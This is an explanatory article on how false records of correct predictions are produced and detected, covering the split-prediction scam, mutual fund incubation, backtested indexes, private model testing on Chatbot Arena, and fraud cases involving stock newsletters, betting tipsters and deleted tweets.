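# Selected and Fabricated Prediction Records, and How Generative AI Could Scale Them

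## How a false record of correct predictions is made

A split-prediction scheme is a confidence trick in which someone sends opposite predictions about the same event to different groups of people, then writes again only to the group that received the correct one. After several rounds, a few people have seen only correct predictions, even though the sender was guessing. Many writers call this the Baltimore stockbroker scam. It creates a false track record. A track record is the list of past predictions or returns that a person or firm offers as evidence of skill. Cruder ways to fake one include leaving out failures and inventing successes. Generative AI, software that produces text, speech or images on request, is relevant to all these methods because it can cheaply produce many different messages for many different people.

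### One recipient and the whole list

The best-known version comes from *Innumeracy* (1988), a popular book on mathematical illiteracy by the mathematician John Allen Paulos. A stock market adviser unknown to the recipient sends a letter on good stationery. He mentions an elaborate computer model and inside contacts, and predicts that a certain stock index will rise. This prediction and the next five weekly ones are correct. The adviser then asks for money in return for the seventh. *A Brilliant Stock Market Scam* quotes the passage, in which Paulos asks readers whether they would pay.

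*Letters from a clairvoyant* (van Maanen, 2015) retells the story of an adviser who sends 32,000 letters, half predicting that an index will rise and half that it will fall. He writes again only to the 16,000 people who received the correct prediction, telling half of them that the index will rise and the other half that it will fall. He continues this way until 500 people have each received six correct predictions. If all of them pay $500, he collects $250,000.

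The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,024 recipients and ten yes-or-no events. Each event halves the list, to 512, then 256, and so on, until after the tenth event one person is left who has received ten correct predictions. In general, a list of N people leaves

N / 2^k

people with a perfect record after k rounds, and the number of messages the sender needs is

N + N/2 + N/4 + … + N/2^(k−1) = 2N(1 − 1/2^k),

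which is always less than 2N. For 1,024 people and ten rounds it comes to 2,046. Each extra correct prediction requires a list twice as long, so a run of twenty takes more than a million people.

Events with more than two outcomes use up the list faster. If m outcomes are possible, the sender splits the list m ways each time, and N/m^k people remain after k events. To leave one person with five correct predictions in a row, the sender needs 7,776 people for six-horse races but 32 for yes-or-no events. The illusionist Derren Brown did something of this kind on British television in 2008. Ellenberg writes in *Betting On Math*, an extract from his book *How Not to Be Wrong*, that Brown mailed different racing picks to thousands of people and ended up with one who believed Brown had a foolproof system. Brown then explained the trick on air.

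The last recipient's reasoning can be set out in steps:

1. The adviser made ten predictions.
2. All ten were correct.
3. Someone guessing at fifty-fifty events gets ten out of ten about once in 1,024 tries.
4. So the adviser is probably not guessing.

Steps 2 and 3 are sound, but step 1 is wrong because the adviser made twenty predictions, a yes and a no for each event, and ten of them were wrong. Of the messages sent, 1,023 were right and 1,023 were wrong, as expected from coin flips. How much weight a reader should give a run of correct predictions without seeing the other messages is a harder statistical question.

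A *branch* is one version of a prediction sequence, which the sender sends to a separate group. For example, "up, down, up" is one branch and "up, down, down" is another. An *audience segment* is a group of people who see a version of a message that others do not see. In the letter scheme, everyone still on the list before the next split has received the same letters. Two satisfied recipients who compare notes will therefore often find that their records agree, and will probably trust the adviser more. Only someone the adviser has dropped can show them a wrong prediction, and that person had little reason to save a stranger's bad forecast.

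### All the predictions in one message

The letter scheme is slow, which Pun, Parsons and colleagues (2008) considered the main obstacle to moving it online. In *Predictions about the prediction scam*, these computer security researchers at the University of Calgary noted that other old confidence games had turned into spam, while this one was "conspicuous by its electronic absence". In their example, the sender starts with 32 people and has four believers after three rounds. He has to hold people's interest while the real events take place, and a spam filter could block him at each further round of email.

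Their answer is based on the parlay, a single bet on several games that pays only if every pick is correct. For ten games, the sender puts all ten predictions into one email to each recipient, which gives the filter one chance to catch the fraud instead of ten. Ten games have 1,024 possible combinations of winners, so the sender emails a different combination to each of 1,024 recipients. After the games, one recipient has an email, dated before the first game, that predicted all ten winners correctly.

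This variant needs about half as many messages as the letter scheme, but it needs 1,024 different texts instead of twenty (two per round). It also leaves better evidence. If each combination goes to one person, any two recipients who compare emails will see that they differ, even before the first game starts. Everyone whose combination turns out to be wrong also has a complete list showing the mistakes.

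Pun and colleagues forecast that the scam would probably succeed once it reached the internet. They argued that users would not recognize it, and that the sender would not have to persuade anyone because the victim would already have the proof and could verify it independently. They also thought a stock market version could feed pump-and-dump fraud, in which promoters talk up a share they own and sell it as the price rises. They ran no trial and reported no case, so the forecast rests on how persuasive a run of correct predictions would be to someone who opened the emails and remembered them. The point about verification seems sounder to me, and it distinguishes the split from more ordinary ways of faking a record.

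(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "The point about verification is sounder, and it separates the split from the more ordinary ways of faking a record.")

### Selected, fabricated and rewritten records

A *selected record* consists of real predictions or returns with the failures left out. Levene, in *The gambling tips scammer*, remembers working for a share-tipping newsletter whose author recommended 12 to 15 shares a week, advertised the ones that rose and ignored the rest, which were most of them. Checking the listed winners against the results doesn't reveal the missing failures, because the listed winners did win. Counting how many predictions the record should contain is more useful. Levene did this with a betting tipster who advertised two years of winners without a single loser. The tipster promised up to 20 tips a month, so the full record could have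 contained as many as 480.

In a *fabricated record* the predictions, trades or returns never took place. Some fabrications can be detected from dates alone. Sports Illustrated's *1-900-RIPOFFS* (1991), an investigation of American telephone tip services, found a tipster who claimed a ten-year record after five years in business, and another whose advertisement boasting of a great weekend reached the newspaper before the games began. A more careful forger copies real results from the newspaper, so every outcome in the record is correct. The forger still cannot produce a copy of the prediction that existed before the event, so it is worth asking for one.

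A *rewritten record* is a real record that somebody altered after the outcomes were known. Exposing it requires an earlier copy. Sports Illustrated had collected four weeks of picks from The Source, a New York service. After a week in which those picks won 3 and lost 11, a salesman told an anonymous caller from the magazine that the week had gone 3–0. In practice, the categories can be hard to tell apart. The same service advertised a "documented" record of 9–3, which its owner said was from the week before the magazine began counting. That record was selected if he was telling the truth and fabricated if he was not.

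The split-prediction scheme produces a selected record, but the sender selects among people instead of dates. The victim has every message the sender sent him, and every prediction was correct. The postmarks are earlier than the events, and nobody has changed a word. But the record lacks *completeness*, the property of containing every prediction its author made, and the victim can't discover this from his own mail. Ellenberg compares the con to a good magic trick because it gives people something true from which they are likely to draw a false conclusion.

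### Earlier versions, and the search for a real case

Paulos told van Maanen that the scheme grew out of idle talk with friends, one of whom had spent a lot of money on a useless stock newsletter. He also recalled a basic version in an early book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the touting pyramid. The Baltimore name goes back to Frank Deford's novel *Cut 'n' Run* (1973), in which a stockbroker predicts football games in several bars and never returns to the ones where he was wrong.

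The earliest version that van Maanen found is also fiction. In April 1954 the Canadian magazine *Maclean's* printed a story by the journalist Antony Ferry about a clerk who receives correct predictions by post, bets money on a mining share and wins. He learns only afterwards, from a post office official, how the scheme worked. *Alfred Hitchcock Presents* filmed the story in 1957. Ferry's widow remembered him saying only that they had talked about the idea at the newspaper. A real fraud may have inspired the story, since reporters hear about frauds, but her recollection is not evidence of one.

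Several people have said that the scheme really happened. The most detailed account is in *Investment Swindles*, an undated booklet from National Futures Association, the body that polices the American futures industry. "Jim L." telephones 200 people about the price of a commodity. After two calls, 50 of them believe in his forecasts, and he takes half a million dollars from them. The booklet gives no surname, date or court. Crimes of Persuasion, a website about fraud, tells the same story with the same figures in nearly the same words, so it is not independent evidence. In *A Little Happier*, Rubin retells a passage from Daniel Levitin's *The Organized Mind* and writes that the scam actually occurred and that the broker went to prison, but gives no name or date.

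Sports betting provides firmer evidence, though of a smaller scheme. Around 1989 a service called the Lombardi Sports Wire urged one group of customers to bet on Pitt over Notre Dame and another group to bet on Notre Dame. *Sports Illustrated* reported the case, and says that the trade calls this "double-siding" and that it is the oldest trick in the business. Slate's *Slim Pickings* (2005) describes the same practice. Both accounts describe a single split, but neither describes the seller dropping the customers who got the losing pick and splitting the rest again. The twelve convictions in the *Sports Illustrated* article were for a different fraud, in which a Florida service promised refunds it never paid and then threatened its customers.

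The nearest thing to a prosecuted case is described in *Audacious Fraud*, a New Zealand court report of 1939. The accused had 7,000 racing circulars printed, sent out more than 2,000, and took over £100 in fees. Some clients who had received the name of a winner then got a demand for £10 for the next one. This is consistent with a split, in which he sent different horses to different clients, but also with sending everybody the same horse and asking for money whenever it won. The prosecutor's description of the circulars and fees does not show which he did.

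Other tipster cases involved different lies. Cory Zeidman pleaded guilty in a sports-betting fraud that used fake names and false claims of special information, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Long Island Resident Pleads Guilty*. Horse & Hound's *Bogus racing tipster served with an injunction* reported that the High Court in Britain granted an injunction against a racing tipster who had invented the experts whose tips he sold.

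None of these postal, racing and commodity cases is a confirmed prosecution of a split-prediction scheme that ran for several rounds. Ellenberg looked for evidence that anyone had carried one out and found none. This is far from proof that nobody has, because court and postal archives remain largely unsearched and the scheme would produce few complaints. People who get a wrong prediction before paying have lost nothing, and a victim who pays for a prediction that turns out wrong may think the adviser's luck ran out.

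Another explanation is that the scheme is a poor way to make money. When escabeche (2012) asked users of the forum MetaFilter for a real case in *Is this famous investment scam real or fiction?*, nobody could name one, but a commenter calculated how many people the scheme would require. To sell 50 subscriptions at $2,000 each after eight correct weekly predictions, a swindler must start with 12,800 people, even if everyone who receives eight correct predictions buys. If one in ten buys, he needs 128,000. A swindler who writes "last week we predicted" a rise, whether or not he did, can send that to the whole list every week without dropping anyone from it.

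## Funds started in private and shown only if they did well

A fund company can get a record like the letter writer's without disappointing any customers, because it can close its bad funds before the public has heard of them. *Incubation* means starting several funds in private and opening to the public only some of them, usually those that did well. It goes like this:

1. The company starts several small funds with its own money or its employees' money.
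2. It runs them long enough to produce a track record.
3. It opens some of them to the public and closes the rest.
4. It advertises the returns that the open funds earned while they were private.

Suppose a company starts eight funds, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. On average, one of the eight will beat the market three years running, even if none of the managers has any skill. An investor who checks that fund's returns will find them accurate, but the record is selected because the company has left out the seven funds that failed.

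### Finding the funds that never opened

Private funds are hard to study because they have no ticker, the short code investors use to look up a fund. Fund companies also often don't report them to the firms that compile fund data, according to an article from the Darden School of Business, where the finance professor Richard Evans teaches. But US rules require fund companies to preserve the histories of closed funds in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Evans used these filings to find funds that other researchers had missed.

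In *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, Evans (2009) looked for funds that had entered two large databases some time after they started, which meant somebody had filled in the earlier returns afterwards. He kept those in which the fund company had owned more than 25% of the shares during the private period. For example, Putnam Investments owned all of the Putnam Research Fund in August 1995 and remained a principal shareholder until 1998. Evans then searched the same companies' filings for funds that had closed while the company was still a principal shareholder.

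Evans found 172 incubated funds that had opened to the public and 55 that had closed. While private, the funds that later opened earned an average of 1.31% a month and those that closed earned 0.18%, a gap of more than 13% a year. There were fewer closed funds than one might expect if companies routinely start a dozen funds to get one winner, but Evans searched only companies that had opened at least one incubated fund, so his count leaves out any company that closed all its private funds.

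*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) compares incubated funds with other funds from 1996 to 2005, when companies incubated almost a quarter of new funds. During incubation, these funds outperformed the others by 3.5%, adjusted for risk, and they attracted more money when they opened to the public. Their performance advantage disappeared after they opened. The Darden article describes one company that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its performance as a public fund was mediocre.

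The disappearance is what one would expect if the winners had been lucky, but luck may not be the only cause. A manager who is good at investing $1 million may have no advantage with $2 billion. Some companies also help their private funds in ways that stop once the funds open to the public, according to *Star Creation*, a law review article on incubation. In all three cases, the private record is a poor guide to what investors will earn in the public fund.

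In the 2009 results, the large gap between opened and closed funds was in raw returns, and Evans found no significant gap after adjusting for risk. He had enough data to run the standard risk models on only 20 of the closed funds, so those tests could easily have missed a real difference. But he also found no significant gap when he compared each fund with the average for its type, a simpler test that included all 55 closed funds. Evans concludes that companies choose which funds to open by raw return because many investors look at raw returns.

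### Removing the private returns

To measure fund performance accurately, researchers have to remove the returns from incubation. A ticker-date filter discards all returns from before the fund got its ticker. Companies get the ticker when they open the fund, so this removes only the private record. An age filter discards the first years of every fund. This also loses some public returns, but incubation always comes at the beginning of a fund's life, so a long enough cut removes it. Evans found that both filters eliminated the bias, which the Darden article puts at 0.84% of risk-adjusted return when every fund counts equally.

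Discarding small funds did not remove the bias, probably because a fund's size does not show when it opened to the public. A company can put enough of its own money into a private fund to pass the filter, and a fund that has been public for years may still be small. A size filter may also introduce selection bias, because funds that do badly after opening attract little money and are more likely to drop out of the data. An investor looking at a single fund can apply the ticker-date filter's rule by checking when the fund opened to the public and ignoring its earlier record.

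### Why companies also open funds that did badly

Fund companies often open incubated funds to the public even when they have done poorly, so incubation is not only a way to manufacture winners. *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* (Shirley and Stark, 2016) studied 3,610 US stock funds from 1999 to September 2014 and classified 817 as incubated. Of these, 354 (43%) had done worse during incubation than the average fund with the same investment objective. The incubated funds still outperformed the others on average, by up to 3.41% a year, which is close to Evans's figure.

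Shirley and Stark argue that companies release some underperforming funds because they also earn fees by offering whatever kind of fund investors are buying. The underperforming funds that companies released tended to be in categories that were attracting a lot of money, and to carry less risk than others. If they are right, a company with no public technology fund during a technology boom will open its private one to investors, even if that fund's record is poor.

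This makes incubation look less like a filter for lucky funds, but I would not take the 43% as evidence that returns hardly matter.

Shirley and Stark compared each fund with others that had the same objective. By that measure, a technology fund that gained 40% while its rivals gained 45% underperformed, but its 40% gain would still look impressive in an advertisement. This would fit with Evans's finding that companies choose funds by raw return.

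Shirley and Stark also found that companies released funds sooner when they were doing well and kept the underperformers in private for longer. A company that can choose when to open a fund to the public doesn't need many funds to get a good record, because it can start one and wait for a period of good returns.

Shirley and Stark note that the SEC let companies advertise returns from incubation without reporting the funds they had closed. *Star Creation* recommends making companies disclose more, or banning the practice. Evans told the Darden writer that he would rather teach investors which numbers to look at than regulate. That may not be enough, since Evans himself needed regulatory filings to find the closed funds.

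### The Van Kampen and Dreyfus cases

The best-documented case of an incubated fund is the Van Kampen Growth Fund. The facts come from the SEC's settlement order in *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Alan Sachtleben* (1999). The fund started on December 27, 1995 with money from Van Kampen and people connected with it, partly to build a track record for marketing. For most of 1996 it held between $200,000 and $380,000. It returned 61.99% that year before sales charges, the best result in its category and 20 percentage points ahead of the next fund.

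More than half of the return came from 31 "hot" initial public offerings (IPOs), whose shares rise above the offering price as soon as trading begins. The fund bought only 100 to 400 shares in each. On assets of $300,000, half of a 62% return is about $93,000, or $3,000 per offering. The same $93,000 would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the return of a $110 million fund.

At the end of 1996 the online publication *The Street* questioned the fund's gains and suggested that hot IPOs might explain them. Alan Sachtleben, Van Kampen's chief investment officer for stocks, read the article in January and ordered an internal study. The study recalculated the return as if the fund had bought its IPO shares at the higher price after each offering, and found that IPOs accounted for about a third of the total. The SEC's figure is higher because it includes all the gains on those shares, not just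 the initial jump in price. At a meeting that began two days after the date on the study, the trustees approved opening the fund to the public. Sachtleben spoke there about the fund's performance but did not mention the study.

The fund was open from February 3 to March 14, 1997. In those six weeks it went from 14 shareholders to 14,883 and raised about $109 million. Its advertising showed the 61.99% return and the top ranking but did not disclose the effect of the IPOs. A report to shareholders credited technology, financial and health care shares, and gave four successful investments as examples, none of them an IPO. Press reports quoted company representatives denying that IPOs had made much difference.

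The SEC charged the company and Sachtleben with failing to disclose how much of the return came from IPOs, gains that a much larger fund was unlikely to repeat. Both settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The company paid a $100,000 penalty and Sachtleben paid $25,000. In its press release, *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Former Senior Official Censured and Fined* (1999), the SEC called the case the first of its kind.

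The case shows that a company can mislead investors with a true return from a single private fund. It is not an example of a company caught hiding its failures, because the charge did not concern hidden funds, and nothing in the order suggests that Van Kampen had started other funds alongside this one and closed them. The SEC did not treat incubation itself as unlawful. A footnote simply defines an incubator fund as one that a sponsor creates to establish a track record and test investment techniques before offering it to the public.

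A similar case the next year involved a fund that was open to the public from its first day, the Dreyfus Aggressive Growth Fund, which started in September 1995 with $2 million. According to the SEC's *The Dreyfus Corporation and Michael L. Schonberg* (2000), about 86% of the fund's 81.68% return in its first fiscal year came from first-day gains on IPOs. Its manager, Michael Schonberg, ran three other funds that could have bought the same shares. He gave the new fund shares in 97 of the 109 offerings, while the others received shares in 27, 13 and 5. Dreyfus kept advertising the high return after the fund had grown and begun to lose money. Dreyfus paid $950,000 in the case, and Schonberg paid $50,000.

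In *Investment Management Enforcement in the 21st Century*, Walker (2000), then the SEC's enforcement director, concluded from the two cases that funds advertising their returns may need to disclose IPO gains and other events that may not happen again. Companies could make these disclosures and still leave out every fund they had closed.

### Indexes launched on strong backtests

Incubating a fund takes years and some real money, but neither is needed for a *backtest*, which calculates the return a strategy would have earned on past data. A company that designs a stock index can try thousands of rules on old prices and launch only the one with the best result. The discarded rules leave no filings, so outsiders can't count them, but researchers can still compare the launched indexes' performance before and after they went live.

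In 2012 Vanguard, a large fund company, compared the backtested and live performance of indexes tracked by exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds that trade like shares. ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported that the indexes beat the US stock market by an average of 10.31% a year in five years of backtests, then trailed it by 0.93% a year in the five years after launch. PLANADVISER's *Vanguard Principal Advises Against "Rearview Mirror Investing"* reported that 87% of the indexes beat the market in the backtests, but only 51% did so after launch. The second figure is about what chance would produce.

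A fall of this kind could have innocent causes. Huang, Song and Xiang (2024), in *The Smart Beta Mirage*, tested several of them on "smart beta" indexes, which choose and weight shares by a formula instead of by company size. After allowing for market risk, the indexes had gained 2.77% a year before an ETF tracking them was listed, and lost 0.44% a year afterwards. They compared each index with others of the same style, to see whether the whole style had gone out of favor, and checked whether funds that attracted more money did worse. Neither possibility explained the decline.

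The falls did fit the amount of freedom the designers had. Indexes that combined several investment styles had the best backtests and the largest falls. The fall was also larger where the ETF company had more control over the index, and smaller where the index's shares had to come from an existing index. This is what one would expect if designers had tried many formulas and kept the best. Funds with better backtests also attracted more money in their first year.

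Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, reached a different conclusion about 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten financial institutions had sold to pension funds and other large investors. Their average return, adjusted to a common level of risk, was 4.1% in the year before launch and 1.0% in the year after. Liu attributes most of the good backtests to market conditions that had favored every strategy of the same type. Returns fell most for strategies launched after their type had done unusually well.

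The two studies disagree about timing, which Huang and colleagues tested and rejected as an explanation, but each may be right about the products it covers. Under Liu's explanation, selection could also have contributed, because the data omit strategies that the institutions tested but never launched. Liu therefore treats the measured fall as a minimum. A buyer can check whether favorable conditions helped a backtest by comparing it with the returns of similar strategies over the same dates, but can learn about discarded formulas only if the designer discloses them.

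### Private tests in AI model rankings

The same problem has come up in rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and AI companies advertise high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several versions of a model there under false names and publish only one version's score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025.

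Scores depend partly on which questions and voters a model gets, so the best of several scores tends to be too high even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions.

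Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they disclosed this. A more serious limitation is that the researchers could not see the scores of other companies' private versions. They could count Meta's tests, but they could not measure how much Meta gained from them or confirm that it published its best result.

The site's operator, now called Arena, disputed much of this. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit several versions. It also said that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen. It estimated that a company that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. The scores of the identical copies, it said, were within the normal margin of error.

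The last point is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two scores within the margin of error will choose the higher one. The point about new votes is better, because votes cast after a model's release can gradually correct a lucky score, whereas a fund's private returns stay in its record forever. If the versions really differ in quality, private testing also helps a company find the best one, which is useful to everybody.

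In May 2025 the operator, then called LMArena, began marking a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions at once (LMArena, 2025). The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. By October 2026 the operator had dropped the threshold of ten. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of any model tested anonymously before release is preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes, a number the policy does not specify.

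Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish the score of every version, including the private ones, and suggested a limit of three versions per company at a time. Arena's policy still allows several private versions, and Arena sends their results only to the company that made them. New votes can correct an inflated score, but readers of the ranking still can't tell how many versions the company tried.

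## Newsletters and tip sellers with selected or invented records

People who sell stock tips or betting picks can make up a record, whereas a fund company has to run real funds before it can choose among them, and an index designer has to do a calculation. Most public information about sellers who made up records comes from regulators' complaints. The defendants usually settled, so courts never tested many of the details.

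### The Hunter brothers' stock-picking robot

In 2007 Alexander and Thomas Hunter, 16-year-old twins in Britain, began selling an email newsletter of stock picks by a trading robot called Marl. A subscription cost $47 a year. The picks were penny stocks, very cheap shares in small companies. According to the SEC (2012), the twins told customers that a former programmer of trading algorithms at a large investment bank had designed the robot.

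SEC Actions, a blog about the regulator's cases, reported that their website promised returns of 34% a week and listed past picks that had risen by 200% to 400%. UPI (2012) quoted an advertisement claiming that investing $5,000 in each of Marl's trades over four months would have made a profit of $387,684. Compounded for a year, a return of 34% a week would turn $100 into about $400 million, so readers could have rejected that claim without checking any trades.

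The SEC alleged that the robot, Marl, did not pick stocks. The twins offered on another website to promote shares for a fee, and Marl's picks were the shares that promoters had paid them to recommend. They also sold a home version of the robot for $97. When Alexander Hunter invited freelance programmers to bid to write the home version, he told them it should "not actually find stocks at all" and should fetch whatever names he had put in his database.

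Some of the price rises were real. The twins sent out the newsletter near the start of trading, subscribers rushed to buy, and the price jumped before falling steeply. SEC Actions reports that 13 promoted shares rose by 10% to 300%. A list of those rises would match market prices, but the newsletter had caused them, and subscribers who bought during the jump often held shares worth less later that day.

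The SEC said that the twins had defrauded about 75,000 investors and had received at least $1.2 million from customers and $1.865 million from promoters. When British authorities froze their bank account, the twins responded by opening one in Panama. The SEC sued in April 2012 and announced a settlement in March 2013. Alexander agreed to pay $100,000 and Thomas $75,000, together less than 6% of the money the SEC said they had received, and neither admitted or denied the allegations.

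### WealthPress and trades found in old prices

Unlike the Hunters, who did send out their picks, the Florida company WealthPress allegedly advertised successful alerts that it had never sent to anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, made this accusation in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023).

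WealthPress had sold at least 85 services, each with its own supposed expert. In a sales video for one of them, Blitz Alerts, the expert said his system had alerted subscribers to a trade in the retailer Nordstrom that made over 400% overnight. He said two more alerts a week later had returned $7,330 and $12,100 on investments of $1,000. He told viewers the Nordstrom trade was "not a hypothetical example" and that he had placed it himself.

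The FTC alleged that WealthPress had often searched old prices for large jumps and then pretended that its service had predicted them. This produces a fabricated record in which every price is correct. The dates were wrong because all three trades took place before the company offered Blitz Alerts to the public, when there were no subscribers to alert.

A record fabricated by starting from past price jumps is worse evidence than an honest backtest. An honest backtest applies a chosen rule to all the past data, so the result includes the losing trades. The fabricator picks only winning trades and doesn't need a rule at all.

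The FTC said when it announced a settlement with WealthPress that Mastercard had put the company on a list of problem merchants because so many customers demanded refunds or disputed charges. WealthPress and its two owners agreed to pay more than $1.2 million for refunds, and the company also agreed to a $500,000 civil penalty.

### RagingBull's winning trades

RagingBull.com advertised its stock and options alerts with selected winning trades by its instructors, many with gains of over 100% and some as high as 1,600%. The FTC called these trades atypical in its *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2022). The company advertised its two founders, Jeff Bishop and Jason Bond, as trading millionaires, but the FTC alleged that they had "substantial and persistent losses" from trading and got most of their income from subscriptions. Over five years,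 Bishop's holding company received more than $36 million from RagingBull, and Bond's received more than $12 million.

A marketing email from March 2020 shows how an advertiser can hide a bad year. Bond wrote that he had made over 180% in 2015, 330% in 2016 and $284,000 in 2017, and that 2018 was "no different". He later told New Hampshire's securities regulator that he had lost money in 2018. The email gives figures for the three good years but none for 2018, an omission a careful reader could have noticed without access to his accounts.

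The FTC alleged that RagingBull defrauded customers of more than $197 million in three years. The company and its founders settled for $2.425 million in March 2022, according to the FTC, which also said that RagingBull had never tracked its customers' results. Kyle Dennis, a RagingBull instructor, made over $13.6 million. The FTC obtained an order barring Dennis from making further false claims, but a Supreme Court ruling in a different case prevented it from seeking any of his money for refunds.

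Even a true trading record may be a poor guide to customers' own prospects. Warrior Trading advertised "$101,280.47 in Verified Profits" from part-time trading in under 45 days. The FTC alleged that the vast majority of the company's customer accounts had lost money.

### Betting tipsters

Some betting fraudsters invent their sources instead of their results. Cory Zeidman pleaded guilty to selling picks on false claims of special information, and his partners used radio advertisements to find customers. Prosecutors said the information was fictitious or came from the group's own internet research, according to the poker magazine Card Player. Public Gaming's *Professional Poker Player Cory Zeidman, former WSOP bracelet winner, arrested* (2022) puts the alleged takings at more than $25 million between 2004 and 2020.

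The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that a man named Boscarino advertised a 74% winning record online, along with gains of 14% to 1,204% by a gambler he called Anthony G. One customer sent him $50,000. Boscarino gambled with the money and spent it on his household, and in August 2010 he faced an 88-count indictment for fraud, tax evasion and other offenses. The 74% claim had helped him take in millions, although the newspaper called it laughable on its face.

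Another operator, Turnipseede, told about 72 investors that his betting companies used an algorithm that earned double-digit returns. They gave him over $8.5 million between 2015 and 2021. He ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. He pleaded guilty in November 2024, and the Justice Department reported that a judge sent him to prison and ordered him to repay $4.7 million. Such payments to investors make a fabricated record more convincing because the early investors can confirm that they were paid.

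### What independent tracking of newsletters found

Regulators mostly investigate sellers who have attracted complaints, so finding out how ordinary newsletters perform requires recording all their advice as it arrives. Mark Hulbert started doing this in 1980, after a conference at which newsletter editors contradicted one another and all boasted of their past results. He and his analysts subscribed to the newsletters anonymously and published the results in the *Hulbert Financial Digest*, according to Kiplinger's *Investment Newsletters Lose Their Referee*.

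Two well-known studies used his archive, according to the investment research site CXO Advisory. The first, Graham and Harvey's *Market timing ability and volatility implied in investment newsletters' asset allocation recommendations* (1996), examined 237 newsletter strategies from 1980 to 1992. Each strategy specified how much money to hold in stocks and how much in cash. If the editors could foresee the market, they would have recommended more stocks before it rose and fewer before it fell. Graham and Harvey found no evidence that the editors did this.

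Graham and Harvey's 1994 working paper on the same data describes the design more clearly. Each recommendation entered the archive on the day it arrived in the post, so editors could not add good advice afterwards or remove bad advice. Recommendations also stayed in the archive if the newsletter closed. Only 13 of the 237 strategies lasted for the whole period, so a study of long-lived newsletters alone would have left out nearly all the strategies.

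A cautious newsletter usually earns less than the stock market when prices rise, even if its advice is good. Graham and Harvey therefore compared each newsletter with a fixed mix of stocks and cash whose returns varied by the same amount. After trading costs, 200 of the 237 newsletters (84%) did worse than their mix. Graham and Harvey also scaled each newsletter's strategy up or down so that its returns varied as much as the stock market's, and 183 (77%) did worse than the market.

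The editor Bob Nurock had seven entries in the data. One earned 22.5% a year from 1980, while another lost 11.8% a year. An advertisement showing only the first would have presented a selected record, even with every figure correct. The data do not show that Nurock advertised this way, but they show how widely the results can vary when an editor has several strategies to choose from.

Metrick (1999), in *Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data*, studied 153 newsletters' recommendations of individual stocks over 17 years. The data included every transaction, so Metrick could compare each stock with similar ones day by day. The newsletters showed no significant skill on average. Some had excellent records, but Metrick's 1998 working paper reports that there were no more of these than chance would produce, and none was more extreme than expected in a group of that size. Following newsletters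 that had done well in the past did not earn abnormal returns either.

Other studies found slightly more evidence of skill. Graham and Harvey (1997), in *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters*, studied 326 strategies and again found no special information in the group as a whole, but suggested that newsletters on a run of correct market calls might be worth following. *The performance of investment newsletters*, another study of the letters that Hulbert followed, found modest evidence that good raw returns continued, but the evidence disappeared after adjusting for the returns on comparable investments.

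These studies are much better at measuring the average newsletter than at judging a single one. Metrick (2002) explains in *Performance Evaluation in Financial Economics* that even with 100 stocks followed for ten years, the range of plausible estimates for a portfolio's extra return spans about 12 percentage points a year. An editor skilled enough to beat the market by 3% a year could easily look the same as one with no skill.

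Hulbert's longest comparison ran from mid-1980 to January 2016. Fewer than 10% of the advisers with complete data beat the stock market over that period. Those advisers had all lasted more than 35 years, so the share among all newsletters may have been even lower. The digest closed in February 2016 because its owner, Dow Jones, did not consider it profitable.

### Posting many predictions and deleting the wrong ones

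Social media made it possible to produce a selected record in an afternoon. Before the World Cup final on July 13, 2014, a Twitter account called @FifNdhs posted predictions as supposed proof that football's governing body, FIFA, had fixed the match. By the end of the day, it showed four correct predictions: Germany would win 1–0, the win would come in extra time, there would be a goal in the second half of extra time, and Mario Götze would score. The account gained more than 45,000 followers, according to International Business Times' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* (2014).

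The account's owner posted many possible outcomes before the match and deleted the wrong ones afterwards, so the remaining posts had genuine timestamps. Maloy (2014), in *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud*, noted that somebody can do this on a locked account, which only approved followers can read, and unlock it after deleting the wrong guesses. In this case, someone took a screenshot before the deletions.

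The method needs far fewer messages than the letter scheme, which takes 2,046 to give one recipient ten correct predictions. A person can cover ten yes-or-no events with 20 posts, one for each outcome, and then delete the ten wrong ones. Everyone who visits the account after that sees ten correct predictions.

Posting each detail separately also reduces the number of guesses needed. Suppose a match has ten plausible scores, 20 plausible scorers and four periods in which the deciding goal could come. Posting each possibility separately takes 34 posts, while covering every combination of score, scorer and period would take up to 800. Four short predictions are therefore much weaker evidence than one prediction containing the same four details.

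In *Multiple testing, evidence, and football*, the statistician Lumley (2014) similarly wrote that none of the four events was improbable on its own, and that Twitter can prove somebody made a prediction but not that they made no others. He would accept a post as good evidence only if many people had shared it before the match, or if it described something extremely unlikely, such as Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semifinal.

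Someone apparently used the same trick four years later. An account seemed to have foreseen details of the 2018 World Cup final between France and Croatia, but The Guardian Nigeria (2018) reported that critics accused its owner of posting 41 possibilities in private and deleting most of them.

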